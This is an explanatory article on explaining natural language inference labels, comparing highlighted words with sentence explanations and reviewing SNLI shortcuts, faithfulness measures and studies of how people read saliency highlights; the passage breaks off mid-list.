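# Sentence explanations for natural language inference: why highlighted words fall short, and how to generate and test full sentences

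## What natural language inference is and what an explanation of it should do

In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes one sentence, the premise, as given and decides how another, the hypothesis, relates to it. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. Many papers call this task "recognizing textual entailment". Question answering, summarization and fact verification all depend on such judgements, according to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), and developers now also use NLI to check large language models for hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up.

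*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical pair. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick," the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," and the label is contradiction.

That label reflects what a sensible reader would conclude, which is looser than what a logician would accept. 

As Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) put it in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, the question is whether a human given the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, false or neither. The answer depends on knowledge of the world and on conventions. The stick pair, for example, depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same adult. Without it, one adult could be holding a stick while another leaves with nothing, and the sentences would not conflict.

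Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrate this problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, and are neutral if they report different ones. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, few sentences other than universal claims can contradict anything. If they always assume it, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court. Bowman and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having both sentences describe the same photographed scene. Under that convention there is only one adult, so the label is contradiction.

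### Two forms of explanation, and who needs them

An explanation of the label can take two forms. A highlight is a set of input words marked as important; papers also call it a token-level explanation or an extractive rationale. A sentence explanation is one or more connected sentences that say why the label holds, also known as a natural language explanation or free-text rationale. For the stick pair they might look like this, with the highlight in bold:

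| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Highlight | An adult dressed in black **holds** a **stick**. / An adult is walking away, **empty-handed**. |
| Sentence explanation | Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed. |

The highlighted words are one reasonable choice. An annotator wrote the sentence for e-SNLI, a dataset of such explanations collected by Camburu and colleagues. The sentence adds "using hands", a phrase found in neither input, to connect the stick with the empty hands. When the model that chose the label also writes the sentence, the sentence is called a self-explanation.

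People want explanations for different reasons. A fact-checker who sees "contradiction" next to a claim has to decide whether to accept it, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, says users in such settings care about how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. A developer wants to find faults. Camburu and colleagues recall a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but did so using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which the accuracy alone would not reveal. An auditor may have to establish that a system meets a legal or medical requirement, or search its explanations for signs of racial or gender bias, a use that Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) consider in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. That search requires explanations that accurately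 report what the model did.

### SNLI and the hypothesis-only shortcut

The pairs in e-SNLI come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015. It has 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier collections of its type. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption served as the premise and each new one as a hypothesis. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, which made five judgements including the writer's own. At least three of the five agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%, with the most disagreement over neutral pairs. Accuracy on the test set rose from 78.2% for a simple classifier in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021, the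 highest figure listed on Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*.

A model can reach much of that accuracy without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

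The clues come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. When asked for a false sentence, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, since sleeping rules out most other activities. When asked for a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they tended to add a purpose or an adjective, which made those hypotheses longer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, because the worked example for a caption about two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors."

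They also split the test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. A correct label therefore does not show that the model compared the two sentences. It might have labeled the stick pair a contradiction based on the hypothesis alone, and its accuracy would be the same.

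This evidence shows only that a model might have ignored the premise, though. Srikanth and Rudinger took SNLI pairs that a shortcut model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premises by hand, so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They then tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. A model that ignored premises would have kept giving the old labels. RoBERTa gave the new label about 73% of the time, averaged over the six possible label changes, so it was plainly using the premise. Its accuracy was 90% where a contradiction had become an entailment, but only 42% where a neutral pair had become one. A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models with access to both sentences may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task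 and the data.

Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs generated by GPT-4. Researchers are still working on training methods to reduce the effect, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

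Asking for an explanation may help expose the shortcut, because a correct explanation seems much harder to produce from the hypothesis alone than a correct label. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels from hypotheses alone and another, with the same kind of encoder, to write explanations from hypotheses alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second network's explanations scored 6.83 out of 100, counting partial credit. A network that has never seen the premise can't cite its details. The sample is small and the networks are old. Also, a model that sees both sentences could still choose the label by the shortcut and then use the premise to write a respectable explanation.

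### Four qualities that can come apart

How good an explanation is depends on whether we judge its plausibility, faithfulness or usefulness. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what led the model to its label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing these two and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is how much the explanation helps its reader do a task, such as predicting the model's labels or catching its errors.

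Logical validity has a formal definition. For Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, an explanation E is a set of facts that, joined to the premise p, entails the hypothesis h:

p ∪ E ⊨ h

This covers entailment pairs. For a contradiction, the natural counterpart is that the premise and explanation together entail that the hypothesis is false, p ∪ E ⊨ ¬h. Neutral pairs need a different condition, because the explanation has to show that neither the hypothesis nor its negation follows.

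Spelled out, the e-SNLI sentence about the stick makes this argument:

1. The adult holds a stick.
2. Anyone who holds a stick is using their hands.
3. Anyone who is using their hands is not empty-handed.
4. So the adult is not empty-handed.

The conclusion follows from the steps, but it contradicts the hypothesis only if both sentences are about the same adult at the same moment, a premise the annotator left unstated. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, classify such gaps as "missing plausible premise". Most readers would never notice this one, so the explanation is plausible without being strictly valid.

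Step 3 is also false as a general rule, because someone who is clapping uses both hands but is empty-handed. This flaw does not affect validity, which concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the facts supplied. Quan and colleagues added a separate check for overbroad claims and give "all animals are mammals" as an example.

A valid explanation can also be uninformative. "An adult who holds a stick is not walking away empty-handed" rules out the hypothesis if we assume the premise and hypothesis describe the same adult, but it mostly repeats the label, so a reader who doubted the label would learn little from it.

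Faithfulness cannot be judged from the sentence alone, because it depends on the model. Suppose a model has learned that hypotheses containing "empty-handed" are usually contradictions, and labels the stick pair on that basis alone. If it then outputs the e-SNLI sentence, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be that the hypothesis contains a word that usually goes with contradiction. That is unconvincing and invalid as an argument about sticks and hands, but a developer would much prefer it to the plausible explanation.

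The same point applies to explanations written by people. An annotator explains why the label holds, but Siegel and colleagues note that a language model may have relied on something different, such as a spurious correlation. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), distinguishes a correct explanation, which gives the right argument for the true label, from a faithful one, which describes how the model decided.

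How much the difference matters depends on the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. On the stick pair, it might highlight "adult" and "black" when its label is correct and the comma when it is incorrect. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model had used.

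### Label first or explanation first

A predict-then-explain model chooses a label and then writes a sentence explaining it, while an explain-then-predict model writes the sentence first. Camburu and colleagues built networks of both kinds for e-SNLI. Siegel and colleagues apply the same distinction to prompted language models, and they class chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, as explain-then-predict.

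With a language model, the layout of the prompt can determine whether the judgement or the explanation comes first. One prompt in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) contains worked examples that give the judgement before the explanation, and the model follows the same order.

Under predict-then-explain, the model chooses the label before it writes the sentence, so the sentence cannot have influenced the label. The sentence may still accurately describe what did influence it, and Siegel and colleagues call such accuracy explanatory faithfulness. They use "causal faithfulness" for the stricter condition that the prediction depends on the generated text, so the text must at least come first.

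Writing the explanation before the label is not enough, because a model that can still see the premise and hypothesis can choose the label without using the explanation. Camburu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to choose the label from the explanation alone, so the label has to depend on it. The network that wrote the explanation may still have taken a shortcut.

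## How words are highlighted and how the highlights are scored

Most highlighting methods give every word in the pair an importance score, then mark the words that score highest. The scores can come from numbers inside the model, from experiments on its input, or from what people have highlighted before.

Thresholded attention takes the least computation of the highlighting methods. Attention is a part of many language networks that gives some words more weight than others when it combines them. The model computes these weights in choosing a label, so highlighting only requires picking a cut-off and marking every word whose weight is above it. This assumes that a word with a large weight mattered to the label, which researchers dispute.

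LIME ignores the inside of the model and experiments on its input. To explain why a model labelled the stick pair a contradiction, it would treat the hypothesis, "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," like this:

1. Make many copies of the hypothesis with random words deleted, such as "adult walking away".
2. Run each copy through the model with the premise and record the probability of contradiction.
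3. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which words are present, giving most weight to copies with few deletions.
4. Use each word's coefficient in the formula as its importance score.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, writes out the fitting step. Let zᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, p(z) the recorded probability, and w(z) a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME chooses the coefficients φ that minimise

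Σ w(z) · [p(z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ)]² + α(φ₁² + … + φₘ²)

The sum runs over the copies, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. If the model gives 0.9 to every copy that contains "empty-handed" and 0.2 to every copy that lacks it, the coefficient for "empty-handed" will be about 0.7 and the others will be near zero. The formula holds only for small changes to this one pair, so each new pair needs a new formula.

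Anchors, a related method, replaces words instead of deleting them. It searches for a set of words that keeps the model's label the same when the other words change. If the model still predicts "contradiction" whatever words surround "empty-handed", then "empty-handed" is an anchor by itself.

A fourth approach is to train a tagger on pairs that people have highlighted, so that it predicts which words a person would mark. This needs a lot of annotated data, which e-SNLI supplies.

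Gradient methods, another common way to score words, measure how much the model's output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. They are fast, but Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, found that these methods often score "not" too low, even though deleting it can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

Shapley scores, which come from game theory, measure what a word adds on average when it joins different subsets of the other words. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, give the formula for word i in an input F:

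φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every subset of the other words, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. Suppose either of two words is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so a method that deletes one word at a time would score both at zero. Each word's Shapley score is ½, because adding it first raises the output by 1 and adding it second raises it by 0. A pair with 20 words has about a million subsets, so in practice Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of them. Delaunay used at most 512 subsets per input.

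### An early comparison on e-SNLI

*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2019) tested how well attention, LIME, Anchors and a trained tagger picked out the words that e-SNLI's annotators highlighted. The NLI model was simple even for its time. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, encoded the premise and the hypothesis separately. An attention layer then scored each premise word against the final state of the hypothesis, and each hypothesis word against the final state of the premise. A small classifier chose the label from the result, with about 81% accuracy.

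Nothing in ordinary training makes attention weights resemble human highlights. Thorne and colleagues therefore added three penalties, or regularisers, to the training objective. They did not train on the highlights themselves, though they did use some to choose between versions of the model. With aᵖ for the premise weights and aʰ for the hypothesis weights, the penalties for one pair are:

- R₁ = H(aᵖ) + H(aʰ), where H is entropy, which is high when the weights are spread evenly. This favours a few large weights.
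- R₂ = (max aᵖ − t)² + (max aʰ − 1)², where t is 1 for entailment and contradiction and 0 for neutral. This pushes the model to pick at least one word from each sentence, except that a neutral pair should have no premise words, following e-SNLI's annotation rules.
- R₃ = (min aᵖ)² + (min aʰ)². This pushes at least one weight towards zero, so that the model does not pick every word.

The full objective is the usual loss for wrong labels plus αR₁ + βR₂ + γR₃, where α, β and γ set the strength of each penalty. R₁ and R₂ conflict over the premise weights on neutral pairs. The weights add up to one, so the largest can be small only if they are spread evenly, which R₁ penalises.

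In the results below, precision (P) is the percentage of the method's marked words that annotators also marked, and recall (R) is the percentage of the annotators' marked words that the method also marked. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The last row is a check calculated from the precision that Thorne and colleagues report for marking every word.

| Method | Premise F1 | Premise P / R | Hypothesis F1 | Hypothesis P / R | Seconds per pair |
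|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tagger | 55.70 | 86.91 / 40.98 | 65.41 | 81.16 / 54.79 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 53.72 | 60.56 / 48.28 | 61.58 | 57.04 / 66.92 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.14 | 42.06 / 20.04 | 58.03 | 53.12 / 63.94 | 10 |
| Attention | 19.56 | 19.96 / 19.67 | 39.89 | 46.70 / 34.92 | 0.01 |
| Attention + R₁ | 16.12 | 16.59 / 15.67 | 46.01 | 50.02 / 42.44 | – |
| Attention + R₂ + R₃ | 19.13 | 18.19 / 20.18 | 51.00 | 51.29 / 50.73 | – |
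| Attention + all three | 22.18 | 19.23 / 26.21 | 57.78 | 53.38 / 62.97 | – |
| Mark every word | about 31 | 18.5 / 100 | about 52 | 35.2 / 100 | – |

Marking every word includes all the words the annotators marked, so recall is 100%. On the premise, precision is 18.5%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.185 × 1 / 1.185, or about 31%. Anchors and all four versions of attention score lower. On the hypothesis, marking every word gives an F1 of 52%, and Anchors and attention with all three penalties beat that by only about six points.

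This check is approximate because Thorne and colleagues do not explain how they averaged over pairs. But the same formula reproduces nearly all their F1 scores from the precision and recall listed beside them, so a different averaging method probably wouldn't resolve the problem with the score for attention on the premise.

The tagger's high score is less impressive than it looks because the tagger tended to mark words that are often highlighted, such as "man", "woman", "dog" and "people", rather than the words that decided the label of the particular pair. LIME came within two points of the tagger's score on the premise without any training on highlights, but it took 64 seconds per pair on a single processor thread.

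Thorne and colleagues blame the poor premise results partly on their model, which encodes the two sentences separately. In NLI the label depends on how the sentences relate, so they argue that an explanation should compare pairs of words, such as synonyms. In the stick pair, for example, "stick" matters only because of "empty-handed".

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT, a much stronger language model. They also added a second output to the same network. To train it, they deleted random spans of words from each pair, found the deletion that changed the label probabilities most, and trained the new output to highlight those words. After training, this method needed one run of the network per explanation, while LIME needed 5,000. Its F1 was 60.9% on the premise and 66.0% on the hypothesis, compared with 54.7% and 59.3% for LIME.

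The problem with marking everything seems to recur here. Kim and colleagues chose cut-offs that maximised F1, and their method had 100% recall and 49.2% precision on hypotheses, which suggests it marked nearly every word. LIME shows the same pattern on premises, with 100% recall and 37.6% precision. If LIME did mark nearly everything, its precision should have been close to the 18.5% in the earlier paper. The two papers therefore probably did not score the same pairs in the same way, which makes their F1 scores hard to compare.

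### What agreement with people measures

All these scores compare a method's highlights with human ones, so they measure plausibility, not whether the highlighted words influenced the model. For example, the model described earlier labels the stick pair a contradiction because of "empty-handed" alone. An accurate highlight would mark only that word. If an annotator also marked "holds" and "stick" in the premise, the accurate highlight would have a premise recall of zero. A tagger that marked all three words would get a perfect score, even though the model had ignored two of them.

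Agreement measures even plausibility only indirectly, since nobody asked readers whether they found the highlights convincing. It also means little when the model's label is wrong, because the annotators were justifying a different one. Delaunay therefore measures agreement only on inputs that the model labelled correctly.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) argues that agreement with human highlights is a more principled standard than faithfulness in high-stakes settings, where people have to understand the explanation, and that tests of faithfulness have serious faults. The faults are real, but they don't make agreement a substitute for testing faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined judge, who mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's actual reasoning, would be no less likely to do so if the highlights matched human ones perfectly.

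### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual faithfulness tests for highlights remove words and see what happens to the model's output. Let x be the full input, y the label the model chose, h the highlighted words, and x \ h the input without them. The two standard scores, which a benchmark called ERASER defined in 2020, are:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x \ h)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | h)

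Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difference between "necessary" and "nearly sufficient" evidence. Sun and colleagues instead define sufficiency as how often the remaining words preserve the label, so higher is better in their formula.

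Take a model that relies on "empty-handed" and gives the stick pair a 0.95 probability of contradiction. With invented but realistic numbers, two possible highlights would score as follows:

| Highlight | Probability without these words | Probability with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "empty-handed" | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| "holds", "stick" | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

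The scores correctly favour the word that the model used. But highlighting the whole input would give perfect sufficiency and usually high comprehensiveness, so evaluators compare methods at equal numbers of words. Delaunay, for example, averages the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that comparisons can mislead when methods keep different numbers of words. They examined a "soft" version of the two tests, which blanks out each word with a probability that depends on its importance score. On film reviews, random importance scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version). Four gradient methods kept about 20 words and got less than 0.09. When every method had to keep the same expected number of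 words, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models they tested.

A harder problem is that deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data. "Holds stick empty-handed" is not a sentence, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it processed the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to highlighting methods that alter the input, and faults gradient methods for capturing only sensitivity to tiny changes. Mihaila adds that a network may be able to reach the same answer in several ways, so removing an important word can have little effect.

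The way evaluators remove words also affects the scores. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, the comprehensiveness of Kernel SHAP on e-SNLI fell from 0.658 to 0.584, while that of randomly chosen words rose from 0.195 to 0.297, shrinking Kernel SHAP's lead from 0.463 to 0.287.

### Which methods do best

LIME and Kernel SHAP remain standard choices. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both because they tend to do well on faithfulness tests and give more comprehensive highlights than attention. They have an advantage on these tests because they find important words by removing words, and the tests score highlights the same way.

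Delaunay's study is the most recent to test them on e-SNLI. It used decision models, which return a probability for each label without writing any text. The results below are for Tev1-0.8B, a small model from Together AI, on a sample of only 100 inputs, some of which were invented emergency-room notes. The last column gives the percentage of top-ranked words that at least two of three annotators had highlighted.

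| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word at a time | 0.591 | 0.277 | 59.1% |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 57.5% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 56.5% |
| Random words | 0.195 | 0.528 | 21.6% |

All three methods are far better than chance, and the differences between them are small. Deleting one word at a time has the lowest comprehensiveness but agrees best with people.

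Larger differences appeared when Delaunay controlled which words caused the model's decision. Delaunay instructed the model to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained any of several code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When a note contained three of them, any one was enough, so deleting a single word barely changed the output. Kernel SHAP always ranked the three code words highest. When Delaunay deleted one word at a time, only 64% of the top three words were code words, and with LIME only 57% were. The notes are artificial, but the evidence is unusually strong because the words that caused the decision were known. An SNLI hypothesis containing both "nobody" and "sleeping", each of which strongly suggests contradiction, could cause the same problem.

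Running time also depends on the model. Computing an explanation from 512 subsets took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models. Delaunay gives a time of 4 to 41 minutes for the same job with a language model that writes out its answer.

Sun and colleagues compared Shapley scores, attention and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They tested the language models BERT and BART on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, and scored the highlights on faithfulness, agreement with human highlights, simulatability and complexity. They tested highlighted pairs and spans as well as single words. For single words, attention scored highest on comprehensiveness with BERT, and Shapley scored highest with BART.

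The highlights agreed poorly with people's. On SNLI, a random ranking of words scored 76.3% for BERT and 73.3% for BART, which is high because so many words counted as correct. Attention beat the random ranking by about a point or less, and the other two methods scored below it. Shapley, the most comprehensive method on BART, scored 65.7% there. Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful highlights may be less plausible to people.

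Simulatability is how well an observer given the explanation can predict the model's output. The observer here was a second network trained for the task. On SNLI with BERT, its F1 rose from 84.7% without highlights to 87.4% with Shapley highlights, 86.0% with integrated gradients and 85.7% with attention. Complexity measures how evenly a method spreads its importance scores over the words, on the theory that readers find an explanation easier to follow when a few words clearly stand out. Attention had the best complexity score for BERT.

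Thorne and colleagues saw their findings as support for "Attention is not Explanation", a 2019 paper in which Jain and Wallace found that attention often disagrees with other measures of importance. But Thorne and colleagues had compared attention only with human highlights, so their results could not show that it was unfaithful. More direct tests have given mixed results. Attention did well on comprehensiveness for BERT, but Huang and Chan found it roughly level with random scores on their version of comprehensiveness for Llama and Mistral, two newer language models.

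How attention weights are read seems to matter a great deal. Mihaila trained a tiny network to predict human highlights from 24 attention weights per word in BERT's last layer. The network was trained on two of three tasks (hate speech, sentiment and grammaticality) and tested on the third, and it beat thirteen existing methods each time. On hate speech, for instance, its F1 was 47.3%, against 39.6% for the best existing method, though the existing methods had no training on highlights. So attention carries information about which words people consider important, but this is again a result about plausibility.

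Huang and Chan found that no method was clearly best on sufficiency across sentiment, question-answering and text-generation tasks. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models needed the surrounding context to do the task at all or because the methods had put the most important words in the wrong order.

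## What highlighted words leave out

A highlight can mark exactly the words that determine a label, but the reader still has to work out why they do. In the stick pair, the reader has to connect "stick" with "empty-handed" by thinking about hands. Most people do this without noticing, but in other pairs the missing step is harder to guess.

### Steps the reader has to supply

Suppose the premise is "A dog is running" and the hypothesis is "An animal is running." The label is entailment, and the words that matter are "dog" and "animal". If the sentences swap places, the same two words matter, but the label becomes neutral. The labels differ because every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, and highlighting the two words doesn't convey this.

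A highlight can also hide a weak reason. *LITEX* (Hong and colleagues, 2025), which classifies explanations by the reasoning they use, compares "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" with "Tall and short are not the same." Both explanations rest on the words "tall" and "short", but only the first gives a reason for a contradiction, because words can differ in meaning without conflicting, as "dog" and "animal" do.

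Highlighted words often leave out a step in the reasoning, a fact that appears in neither sentence. Sun quotes an e-SNLI pair in which the premise is "A woman is asleep at home" and the hypothesis describes a woman giving a shushing sign to a camera. The explanation is that she cannot do both at once. A highlight can mark "asleep" and "shushing sign", but it cannot mark the fact that sleeping people do not make signs.

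Explanations often rely on unstated knowledge of this sort. In Hong and colleagues' sample of e-SNLI explanations, the most common type, at about 31%, relied on social norms, customs or typical causes. Another type relied on everyday facts. For both types, annotators marked only short stretches of text.

Highlighting words does not show readers the assumption behind a label, so they cannot dispute it. Hong and colleagues mention the norm that wearing white to a funeral is inappropriate, which holds in some cultures but not others. A model might rely on this norm to label "The guests are at a funeral" and "The guests are wearing white" a contradiction. A reader from a culture where mourners wear white would reject an explanation that stated the norm, but a highlight would show that reader only "funeral" and "white".

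Neutral pairs cause a different problem, because information missing from the premise can't be highlighted. For example, the premise "A man is playing guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man is playing guitar to pay for college" are a neutral pair because the premise doesn't give his reasons. Marking "to pay for college" shows where the new information is, but not that someone looked for support in the premise and found none. Hong and colleagues found very few marked words in the premise when annotators explained that it did not mention something.

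This makes a highlight on a neutral pair hard to interpret. The model may have compared the sentences properly, or it may have learned that hypotheses stating a purpose are usually neutral, one of the patterns Gururangan and colleagues found in the hypotheses written for SNLI. In both cases, "to pay for college" would be the right phrase to highlight.

Negation and quantifiers change how the other words combine. Adding "no" to the dog sentences reverses the labels:

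| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is running. | An animal is running. | Entailment |
| An animal is running. | A dog is running. | Neutral |
| No dog is running. | No animal is running. | Neutral |
| No animal is running. | No dog is running. | Entailment |

"A dog is running" entails "an animal is running", but adding "no" to both sentences reverses the entailment. "No animal is running" entails "no dog is running", but "no dog is running" doesn't entail "no animal is running", because a horse may be running. Highlighting "no", "dog" and "animal" in both negative pairs would not show that "no" had reversed the direction.

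In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) compared hiding logical words such as "not" and "every" with hiding the same share of words at random. They found that the logical words were particularly important for predicting the labels on MNLI, another NLI dataset.

### Same words, different reasons

Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. Hong and colleagues took 1,002 random pairs from e-SNLI, each with three written explanations and their highlights. For one pair, two annotators who chose the same label both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that people do not wear a tank top in Alaska.

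Each reason is open to a different objection. Someone could wear a tank top under a sweatshirt, and Alaska has warm summer days. A reader who saw only the two marked garments would not know which objection to raise. Hong and colleagues also give the reverse example, in which annotators marked different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

To find out how much annotators' reasons vary, they sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning. In 613 of the 1,002 pairs (61%), the explanations covered more than one type. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral pairs. One annotator did the sorting, but when a second annotator also sorted 201 other explanations, the two agreed closely (a kappa of 0.862, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 61% includes pairs whether or not their highlights matched, so it doesn't estimate how common cases like the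 sweatshirt pair are.

If highlights captured the reason for a label, they should also help a language model write explanations like those people write. Hong and colleagues gave three models sentence pairs with their labels and had them write explanations, either directly or after choosing words to highlight. They scored each explanation by how similar its meaning was to that of the closest human explanation. Highlighting barely changed the score for GPT-4o (0.556 without highlights, 0.554 with them). The score rose from 0.428 to 0.464 for DeepSeek-v3 and fell from 0.466 to 0.367 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models chose the highlights themselves, so bad choices may explain some of the poor results.

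### How people read coloured words

A highlight looks simple to read because a stronger colour means the word mattered more. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read highlights that way.

Fifty crowd workers saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word shaded red at a random strength, unrelated to its length or meaning. The workers understood the shading to show how much each word had influenced a model that judges sentiment. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

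Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that separated the effect of the shade on the ratings from the effects of other properties and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. They ran two more studies, and *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports another two with the same basic design.

| Study | People | Text and supposed task | Source of shading | What affected ratings besides the shade |
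|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues | 50 | English reviews, sentiment | Random | Word length, sentence length, the word's sentiment, its shade relative to the other words, sentences already seen |
| Schuff and colleagues | 25 | German sentences, fact-checking | Random | Word length, sentence length, word position, capital letters, grammatical role, sentences already seen |
| Schuff and colleagues | 60 | English reviews, sentiment | Integrated gradients | Word length, word frequency, shade relative to the other words |
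| Jacovi and colleagues | 64 | English Wikipedia, fact-checking | Random | Word length, neighbouring words, capital letters, grammatical role, sentences already seen |
| Jacovi and colleagues | 36 | English Wikipedia, fact-checking | Shapley scores | Word length, neighbouring words, grammatical role, shade relative to the other words, sentences already seen |

Word length affected the ratings every time. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area behind them. The shade still had by far the largest effect.

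Workers also let their own opinions influence their ratings. They tended to rate strongly positive or negative words as more important than the shading warranted, apparently because such words would matter to a person judging sentiment. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. This habit could cause people to miss shortcuts, which often appear as a strong colour on a word that shouldn't matter.

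The third study also tried two ways to reduce these distortions. Showing importance as bars above the text instead of shading removed the effect of word length, but most of the other effects remained. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors stopped ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

Jacovi and colleagues tested how a word's perceived importance changes when its neighbour has a different shade. With random shading, a word in a common phrase seemed closer in importance to the word on its left, so a strongly shaded "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. A strongly shaded neighbour that did not form a phrase with the word made it seem less important. With Shapley scores, the only clear effect came from right-hand neighbours in the same phrase. Two of the three neighbour effects under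 random shading were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The evidence that neighbours matter is therefore stronger than the evidence about which neighbours matter and how.

The participants in these experiments did not see NLI pairs, although the Shapley scores came from a model trained on MNLI. The experiments also did not compare highlights with sentence explanations, which people may misread in other ways. Still, the results suggest that highlights are not objective, because people can read the same highlight differently.

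### Linking words across the two sentences

Highlighting pairs of words, one from each sentence, is an obvious fix and is in line with what Thorne and colleagues suggested. Sun compares single words, word pairs and pairs of longer spans. In the sentence pair about the stick, a word pair might link "stick" with "empty-handed", and a span pair might link "holds a stick" with "walking away, empty-handed".

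Ray Choudhury and colleagues introduced the method for extracting span pairs in 2023. With attention weights as the starting point, it works like this:

1. Find the attention head, one of several sets of attention weights in a layer, that contributed most to the predicted label.
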